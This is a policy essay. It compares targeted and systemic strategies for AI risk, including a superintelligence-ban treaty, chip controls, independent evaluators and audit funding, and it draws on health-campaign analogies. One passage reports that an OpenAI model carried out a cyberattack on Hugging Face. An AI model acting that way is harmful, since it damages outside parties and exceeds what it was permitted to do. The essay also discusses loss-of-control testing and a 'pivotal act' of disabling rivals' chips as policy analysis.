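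They also object to basing policy on an estimated 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but there are no comparable records for AI catastrophes, and forecasters' guesses often differ by a factor of ten or more. This is a fair criticism of the estimates, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and a government that ignores them still has to act on some view of the danger.

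Their alternative is resilience, which means preparing in advance to limit the harm from shocks that nobody can predict exactly. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend four kinds of policy:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building knowledge and capacity, through research funding, transparency rules and technical experts in government
- preparing defences, including early warning systems and legal protection for whistleblowers
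- spreading power, through competition, several regulators and openly available AI models

The MIRI draft also protects whistleblowers, and its supporters could accept most of the list, but not the policies for spreading power. This is because anyone can download and modify an openly available model, and no inspector can recall it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that these policies might make a superintelligent system harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously and be ready to change course.

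Either strategy could do harm if its supporters are wrong about AI. If AI is a normal technology, central control concentrates power in a few companies and governments, and a flaw in one widely used model exposes everyone who depends on it. If superintelligence is near, wide access gives more people the chance to build it.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by writers at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly and forecasts a profound jump in capabilities within two to ten years. Slow adoption would also offer little protection against criminals, who can use AI without waiting for institutions such as hospitals to reorganise their work. Kapoor and Narayanan accept this in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), and their argument about misuse depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more.

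### Can governments control the chips?

The two camps disagree about whether AI has a bottleneck that governments could control. Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nuclear nonproliferation was enforceable, at enormous cost, because weapons depend on enriched uranium. They see no equivalent for AI, because the methods are widely known, and openly available models are only months behind the best. Scher and colleagues think chips are such a bottleneck. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, and only one company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest patterns.

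Both descriptions can be accurate. Chips constrain anyone who wants to train a leading system, but controlling them does little about models that people have already downloaded, and the constraint weakens as methods improve. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that controls would have to become more and more intrusive to keep working. The ban on research suggests that the MIRI team agrees and is willing to accept that intrusion.

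### Can defences keep up?

Scher and colleagues doubt that resilience will be enough, because AI could produce many dangerous technologies and defences need fail against only one. Suppose it leads to n such technologies, and each has a chance d of being too hard to defend against. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one defeats every defence is:

1 − (1 − d)ⁿ

If each of 20 technologies carries an independent 5 per cent chance of disaster, the probability of at least one disaster is 64 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the true ones. Prohibition has a similar weakness, because inspectors would have to stop every serious attempt in every country.

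Kapoor and Narayanan reply that software able to find security flaws far faster than any person has been freely available for years, and that defenders made it a standard tool. They add that a biological attack requires materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, so governments can intervene at each stage, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA. But they recall that 15-year-olds could bring down major websites when the internet was new, and they expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk during the change to more capable AI.

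In early December 2026, the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Their appeal followed recent advances in cryptography that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #197*, said he could not yet assess. This kind of defence works only if very many organisations adopt it in time, because an attacker can target one that has not.

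Kapoor and Narayanan explain that governments tend to neglect resilience because it requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies, while a president can restrict a few companies by order. Governments can therefore find a targeted policy easier to start even where a systemic one would work better.

### Dangers without a single event

Some AI risks involve no single event that a treaty could prevent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over the economy, government and culture little by little, without a sudden advance in AI or a hostile system.

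*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes one possible path in which companies widely adopt capable AI, it displaces people from paid work, and eventually many people cannot afford what they need. No single company or machine causes the outcome. Much of the prevention would have to happen after developers release their systems, through rules on how organisations use AI and through income support.

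The MIRI agreement would slow this process by limiting new systems, but it would not end it, because employers could keep replacing workers with existing systems. Supporters of systemic strategies can disagree about both the danger and the remedy. Kulveit and colleagues want research, regulation, international coordination and major social changes to limit AI's influence and strengthen people's. Narayanan and Kapoor instead want to make powerful AI more widely available, and they regard gradual harms as serious but unlikely to threaten humanity's existence.

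*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes Kulveit and colleagues' account and points out that, like other gradual scenarios, it assumes AI progress continues without interruption. But people might respond before they lose much influence. For example, voters who lose their jobs could elect governments that tax or restrict AI. Gradual change gives them time to do this, although it may also hide when they need to act.

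Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe how a society could keep responding. It would repeat three steps:

1. Identify and assess the risks that AI creates or makes worse.
2. Identify and assess possible responses.
3. Carry out the suitable ones and measure whether they work.

Resilience, in this sense, is the capacity to keep repeating these steps. The cycle can deal with dangers nobody listed in advance, but it has to run faster than the technology changes. It also works badly when AI causes harm indirectly, as in a gradual loss of human influence.

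A society's resilience is hard to judge before a shock. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes defining the outcome a society wants, identifying the capacities likely to produce it and then designing measures of those capacities. A government could use them to find weaknesses, but it would learn whether it had chosen the right measures only when something went wrong.

### Pivotal acts and pivotal processes

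A related argument is about who should act. Some researchers have discussed a "pivotal act", one large intervention that would take humanity off a dangerous path. For instance, the first group to build a powerful AI might use it to disable the chips of everyone else trying to build one. The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued instead for a "pivotal process", in which many people and institutions bring about the same change through many smaller steps. He accepted that this takes more coordination, but thought it might be more practical and would require taking less extreme risks.

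*Pivotal acts means something specific* defends the original idea against the objection that single heroic acts rarely change the world, arguing that powerful AI has no precedent and might be the exception. This answers a general appeal to history but does not address Critch's practical concern. A group that planned to act alone would have to trust its own judgement and its own AI system, with nobody able to stop it if either was wrong.

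Critch's distinction does not match the one between targeted and systemic strategies. The MIRI agreement is targeted because it aims at a single danger, but it works through a process, since it would need the cooperation of most of the world's governments and MIRI suggests building up to it in stages.

### Pacing the frontier in 2026

The proposals that came closest to being put into practice in 2026 fall between the two strategies. In June, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions move far too slowly for AI. He proposed rules for his own company and its competitors. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, he wanted independent testers to check advanced models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could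 then block a dangerous model, much as the US aviation regulator can ground an unsafe aircraft.

On 12 September Amodei called on the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Anthropic pledged to bring in independent evaluators with the same access as its employees, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on 16 November. It presented the arrangement as meeting its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement between AI companies and the Trump administration. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) praises the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise of employee-level access.

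METR's report on Anthropic was separate from these arrangements, but it gives some idea of what outside evaluators can achieve. Anthropic gave METR confidential data and interviews with its researchers, and METR published how fast the company was moving, which was awkward because the company's head was calling for a slowdown. The report did not slow the company. Anthropic also redacted much of it. McCandlish said that the missing details could help competitors go faster, and accepted that leaving them out made the work harder to check.

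A limit on the speed of AI development would need a way to measure that speed. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that in November OpenAI published figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed this as a measure. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next word in a text. A value of ten is equivalent to choosing among ten equally likely words. A base model has not yet had further training for particular tasks. Such training can make a system much better at hacking, for example, without changing the base model's score, so a regulator who relied on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous advance.

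Amodei followed his September essay with a second one, which set out five principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them:

- companies must assess risks
- outsiders must test and audit their work
- embedded evaluators must have access like that of employees
- a speed limit must prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement
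- the industry must pace its most advanced development

In early December 2026 these were still proposals, and companies were acting on parts of them voluntarily. OpenAI had meanwhile released another leading model, GPT-6.2 Astra.

The speed limit is a targeted measure because it addresses one route to superintelligence. Evaluators are closer to the systemic approach because they can look for several dangers and notice new ones. But they work inside a few companies, and examining a model there does not make a hospital's computers more secure.

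### AI, pandemics and arms control

Some writers on AI have drawn comparisons with public health. In 2023 hundreds of prominent people signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement compares the scale of the dangers but does not discuss how to organise work against them.

Narayanan and Kapoor note that governments have long spent too little on preventing pandemics, and would welcome more spending even if fear of AI-assisted attacks prompted it. But they think it would be a mistake to treat existing dangers as AI risks and concentrate on measures specific to AI. Their position resembles the diagonal approach in health, since fear of one danger would lead to spending that also protects against others. Screening DNA orders is an example, because it can stop a dangerous order whether or not the buyer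 used AI. According to Mowshowitz, the United States had a national policy for such screening by late November 2026.

Scher and colleagues take most of their precedents from arms control. They cite the hundreds of on-site inspections under the 1991 START treaty on nuclear weapons, and the more than 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor. They say these cases show that their measures are feasible, but not that the measures would succeed against superintelligence. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the MIRI team believes that a single failure with superintelligence could be fatal.

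## What the health evidence can and cannot say about AI strategy

Supporters of a ban on superintelligence have looked for precedents in several places, but seldom in public health. A talk on one draft treaty, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, cites the Montreal Protocol, which banned ozone-destroying chemicals, alongside the usual weapons agreements. In MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025), the preferred model is a defensive military alliance in which former enemies unite against an urgent threat.

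Some writers on smallpox offer its eradication as a model for dealing with other health threats. An article in The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, for example, draws nine lessons from the campaign for current and future threats. But Works in Progress' *Pandemic prevention as fire fighting* argues that most diseases that could cause a pandemic lack at least one of the traits that made smallpox easier to stop, such as a slowly mutating virus. If so, the campaign is probably an even poorer guide to managing risks from software than to stopping other viruses.

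None of these writers uses the dispute between campaigns and clinics to choose an AI strategy. The comparisons below between health programmes and AI are new, untested inferences, except where a named source makes them.

### A rule for comparing the two strategies

Suppose a funder has another $10 million to spend. A targeted project would directly cut the risk from AI by an amount a. It would also change society's general protection against AI dangers, which would alter the risk by a further amount, s. If the project trains people whom other institutions can use, s is positive. If it takes staff or attention away from them, s is negative. A systemic project costing the same would cut the risk by b. The targeted project is the better choice if:

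a + s > b

The rule is a deliberate simplification and does not appear in the health or AI literature. The numbers in this example are invented and give each project's effect as expected deaths prevented over twenty years.

| Invented case | a | s | a + s | b | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted project drains shared staff | 600 | −200 | 400 | 500 | Systemic |
| Targeted project trains shared staff | 600 | +100 | 700 | 500 | Targeted |
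| Same drain, much more effective targeted project | 6,000 | −200 | 5,800 | 500 | Targeted |

In the first two cases a and b are close, so the choice depends on s. In the third, a is so large that the drain doesn't change the choice. Anyone arguing about whether targeted work drains other efforts therefore also needs a rough idea of how far apart a and b are.

All three quantities must cover the same harms. A funder who counts only human extinction may think better hospital security achieves almost nothing. One who also counts people harmed by cyberattacks or unfair hiring software will estimate a much higher b.

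We can't get a or b from health evidence. Smallpox vaccination worked because of the properties of the virus and the vaccine, which have no bearing on whether inspectors could find a hidden cluster of chips. We also can't learn from village nurses in Ghana whether a free press or several competing regulators would limit the harm from an AI system.

The health evidence bears only on s, and mainly on whether it is positive or negative. Polio campaigns did the most harm to routine services where they were frequent and took scarce staff, and they left more behind where governments used the money for shared needs. For AI, this suggests four questions:

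- How often does targeted work call on the same specialists as other work?
- Could less specialised people do it instead?
- Is anyone responsible for its effect on other services?
- Who will pay the shared staff when interest in the particular danger fades?

Even in health, researchers still disagree about the size of the effect after decades of household surveys, so nobody should expect to apply a numerical estimate from health to AI.

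### Do warnings about extinction crowd out other concerns?

Targeted work might drain attention, among other things. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already poses risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this view. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether doomsday warnings reduce the public's concern about present harms.

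Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in 2024. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Three groups each read five headlines and their opening lines. One group read about AI's threat to humanity's existence, another about its immediate harms, and the third about its benefits. A control group read no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

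Participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how much they would matter. The existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. The table gives the headlines' effect on ratings of immediate harms such as bias and misinformation.

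| Rating of immediate harms | Study and scale | Change after existential headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Study 1, 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

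The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Testing that many would produce some false positives by chance, so they adjusted the p-values upwards.

Only one of the seven estimates supports the distraction claim. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points out of ten, with a p-value just above the usual threshold of 0.05. The third study did not repeat this result, and its published figures imply a margin of error that rules out a fall of more than about 0.2 points. However, participants in the second study rated one statement about each kind of outcome, while those in the third rated them all, which may have changed how they used the scale.

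This is good evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about present harms. It is weaker evidence about sustained campaigns, because participants answered only one survey. Participants also didn't have to choose between dangers. They could rate every danger ten out of ten, but a minister with ten technical staff can't assign all of them to every problem. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but don't settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

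Hoes told the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. The essay *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and cites the study to support a general presumption against claims that one worry distracts from another. That presumption may be right about public opinion, but the study did not examine institutions.

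People who want public support for a targeted policy may even have reason to talk about present harms. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and report that concern about AI rises when messages deal with nearer harms, such as lost jobs and poor mental health. They add that warnings of extinction have not produced lasting public action.

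### Competition for evaluators and government experts

A shortage of skilled staff is a more plausible bottleneck than a lack of public concern. AI evaluators test what a system can do, how it behaves and whether its safeguards work. NTIA's *Fund and facilitate growth of the accountability ecosystem* (2024) reports that respondents to an earlier US government consultation said there were too few evaluators.

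*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) reports that the pool of evaluators is still small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the companies they are supposed to check. The two groups share friends, careers and ideas about which risks matter. Kalkar and her co-authors work for evaluation organisations, which would gain from more spending on evaluation, but others have made the same complaint.

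New laws will increase the demand. From 2028, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo an annual independent audit for catastrophic risks. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require an assessment every six months. Kalkar and colleagues object that this concentrates evaluation on the developers' most advanced models and neglects everyday uses. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic under which the government would act only on an imminent danger of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. The harm from an employer's software unfairly rejecting job applicants would fall far below that threshold.

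If the few people who test hiring software and hospital systems also have to do the compulsory audits, they will have less time for that testing, much as a health post closes when its only nurse joins a campaign. But nobody seems to have estimated how many other evaluations the audits would displace. The audits would also create jobs, and people would train for them. Other testing could therefore shrink for a few years and then grow, provided the new auditors can do more than one kind of test.

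Governments have to recruit from the same pool. The main US testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Trump administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its counterpart, the British institute. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts British funding at almost six times the American figure, probably because it counts a loan that brings the US centre's funding this year to about $15 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety reports on several 2026 models list weaknesses that the British institute found, but none that the American centre found.

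FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. Polio programmes attracted health workers in much the same way. But AI companies also hire these experts to build and sell products, so risk work explains only part of the shortage.

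The American centre may also be an example of negative s. In June 2026, White House officials told it to stop publishing its assessments of AI models while they carried out an executive order on testing. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* links the decision to alarm about models capable of cyberattacks and to security officials who wanted more influence. The centre kept testing models, but outside researchers lost reports they could have used for other purposes. Officials had good reason to keep some details from attackers, though that does not justify withholding every finding.

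An earlier case concerns the choice of subjects. Serena Oduro, of the research group Data & Society, attended a 2023 workshop to plan the centre's predecessor. In *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America’s Most Vulnerable* (2025), Oduro recalls that a proposed working group on "Society and Technology" became one on "Safety & Security". In 2025 the government told the renamed centre to focus on risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025).

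Both cases suggest that an institution can drop one subject for another even if the public cares about both, but they don't prove that fear of catastrophe was the cause. The administration that narrowed the centre's work also opposed much AI regulation, and in April 2026 it removed the centre's new director after four days, partly because it was hostile to Anthropic, his former employer.

### Tools that serve both strategies

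Some capacity could be useful whichever strategy turns out to be right:

- Incident reports can warn treaty inspectors that systems are escaping control, and tell a hospital how a product has failed elsewhere.
- Independent audits can check whether a company follows its own safety rules, whatever danger the rules address.
- Tests of a model's hacking ability can help a regulator decide whether to restrict it and help network defenders prepare.
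- Better security can stop thieves from copying a powerful model, and it also protects customers' data.

The staff, methods and legal powers behind these tools are easier to share than the results. A freezer for polio vaccine could also store other vaccines, but Kalkar and colleagues think an AI evaluation should apply only to the version and use that the evaluators examined. For example, testing a model's knowledge of biological weapons does not show whether it screens job applicants fairly.

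Auditors also need information from different places. A developer knows how it trained a model, while an employer or hospital knows what happened when people used it. Michigan's unemployment agency relied on an outside company for data from its automated system and could not give the state's auditor complete and timely records. Kalkar and colleagues want to require developers to share information with people who evaluate products built on their models. A law aimed at catastrophic risk could include that duty with little extra burden, and the duty would help people who audit ordinary products.

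Both sides would also benefit from better tests of AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks without constant human direction. Sayash Kapoor told the Associated Press that there is still no standard way to test how safely agents act. Older methods might confirm that an agent booked the right flight but miss a serious mistake it made along the way.

These tools may not reach everyone who needs them, wherever they are developed. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes a fragmented field, concentrated in well-resourced places, with few evaluators from poorer countries. An audit team in San Francisco is of little use to a health ministry elsewhere that has bought an AI system and has nobody to test it.

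### Who pays after a crisis?

A crisis may attract attention without increasing funding. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had carried out a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and tools. At a hearing the next day, Representative Jay Obernolte said the attack showed how urgent the US testing centre's work was. His bill provided $20 million a year, though he thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million. He had already withdrawn an amendment to provide that much because nobody knew the exact amount needed. In November the centre's allocation was still $10 million. Four months is a short time for a budget to change, so this is a reason to worry about delay, but not yet evidence of neglect.

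Companies already pay for many of their own evaluations, but they can choose a lenient evaluator. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate their securities and could go elsewhere if they disliked the result, so risky mortgage securities received top ratings.

Several proposals would separate paying for an evaluation from choosing the evaluator. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) suggests an optional industry fee and a federal body that assigns accredited auditors. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* proposes a fund run by a non-profit organisation. Kalkar and colleagues want a compulsory fee, with a protected reserve for repeating tests and responding to incidents. Anthropic has also called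 for pooled funding, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

The compulsory version looks most likely to last. Under an optional scheme, each company could benefit from public trust in AI while leaving the others to pay, which is the problem Barrett found in eradication. A compulsory fee would continue as long as companies sold AI, even if the public stopped worrying about the danger that prompted it. It would still need a legislature willing to impose it and a regulator the companies could not control.

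Customers and insurers could also pay for audits or require them, as Miles Brundage suggests in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026). This would probably work best for ordinary failures that businesses expect to pay for. No insurer would be left to pay claims after human extinction, so insurance gives companies little reason to prevent it.

Private evaluators could also weaken the case for public ones. Logan Koepke, of the civil rights group Upturn, asked what role government testing plays if companies are encouraged to arrange their own. Some officials had a similar worry about polio campaigns, in which agencies paid for work that health ministries would otherwise have had to do. A government that relies on evaluators hired by companies may have no staff of its own to do the testing if the companies end the contracts.

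### Where the comparison with disease breaks down

The smallpox virus hardly changed during the campaign against it, but AI changes quickly, partly in response to controls. If governments limit the computing power used in training, developers have a reason to find methods that need less. The malaria campaign is a closer parallel, since mosquitoes became resistant to DDT. Such adaptation is a strong objection to any plan with a fixed method and end date. It applies to systemic defences too, because audits go out of date whenever developers change their systems.

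AI differs from smallpox in that businesses and individuals value it. Kalkar and colleagues cite a survey in which 91 per cent of North American respondents said their organisations used AI. This would be a decisive objection to eradicating AI, but Scher and colleagues would let people keep existing systems. The objection is weaker against a ban on superintelligence, which nobody yet has, although companies and governments that hope to profit from it would still resist. The Montreal Protocol is a better precedent than smallpox eradication for such a ban, since it banned useful chemicals. But manufacturers could replace those chemicals, and there may be no substitute for what people hope superintelligence would do.

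The third difference weakens the comparison with eradication the most. Countries could stop vaccinating after smallpox because nobody could catch it any more. If every government banned superintelligence, people would still know how to train AI and would still own chips, so inspections would have to continue. Public health specialists would call a successful ban control rather than eradication. It would not bring the large permanent savings that justified eradicating smallpox. A ban could still be worth its yearly cost, as measles vaccination is, and the MIRI team wants it to last only until researchers can make superintelligence safe.

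Researchers do not yet have an equivalent of a vaccine for AI. The smallpox planners already had a vaccine, and Henderson still wanted any new eradication campaign to succeed first in a large demonstration area. Governments could apply his test to part of an AI treaty by trying chip inspections in a few countries, but they can't safely test whether people would survive superintelligence.

AI policy also has no counterpart to a national network of clinics. Kalkar and colleagues note that there are no agreed criteria or institutions for accrediting AI evaluators. A targeted strategy therefore has less existing capacity to divert than a polio campaign did, although hospitals, courts and existing regulators also have limited staff. The greater danger may be that new institutions come to look for only one kind of harm. Indonesia and Bangladesh combined polio work with routine immunization from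 the beginning and had less trouble sustaining routine immunization. This weakly supports designing AI institutions to serve several purposes from the start.

### The best reply from each side

Supporters of a ban can accept that s is negative and still put the ban first, because they think a is enormous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that superintelligence kills everyone, and a project raises the chance of a fully effective treaty by one percentage point. The project then cuts the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points. With about eight billion people alive, that prevents about eight million deaths in expectation, far more than a shortage of evaluators is likely to cause. The result depends on both probabilities, however. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that anyone can estimate the first one usefully, and a project might not make a treaty any more likely.

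Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can also argue that health campaigns are the wrong comparison. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, draws on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons treaties for ways to check compliance. Persuasion's *Time for a global moratorium on superintelligence* proposes export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against countries that refuse to join, all of which governments already use. On this view, a ban's success depends mainly on whether inspectors can detect cheating in time, which studies of clinics can't show.

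Supporters of systemic strategies can reply that a itself depends on the capacity that a targeted project might drain. A treaty needs inspectors who understand AI, companies that report incidents honestly and a public that trusts the people in charge. The interviews from northern India and Nigeria suggest that weak clinics can hurt a campaign too, by leading some parents to refuse polio vaccine. For AI, the MIRI team's own draft would require American and Chinese inspectors to approve medium-sized training runs, and the United States would have to find its share of those inspectors while its testing centre has no permanent director.
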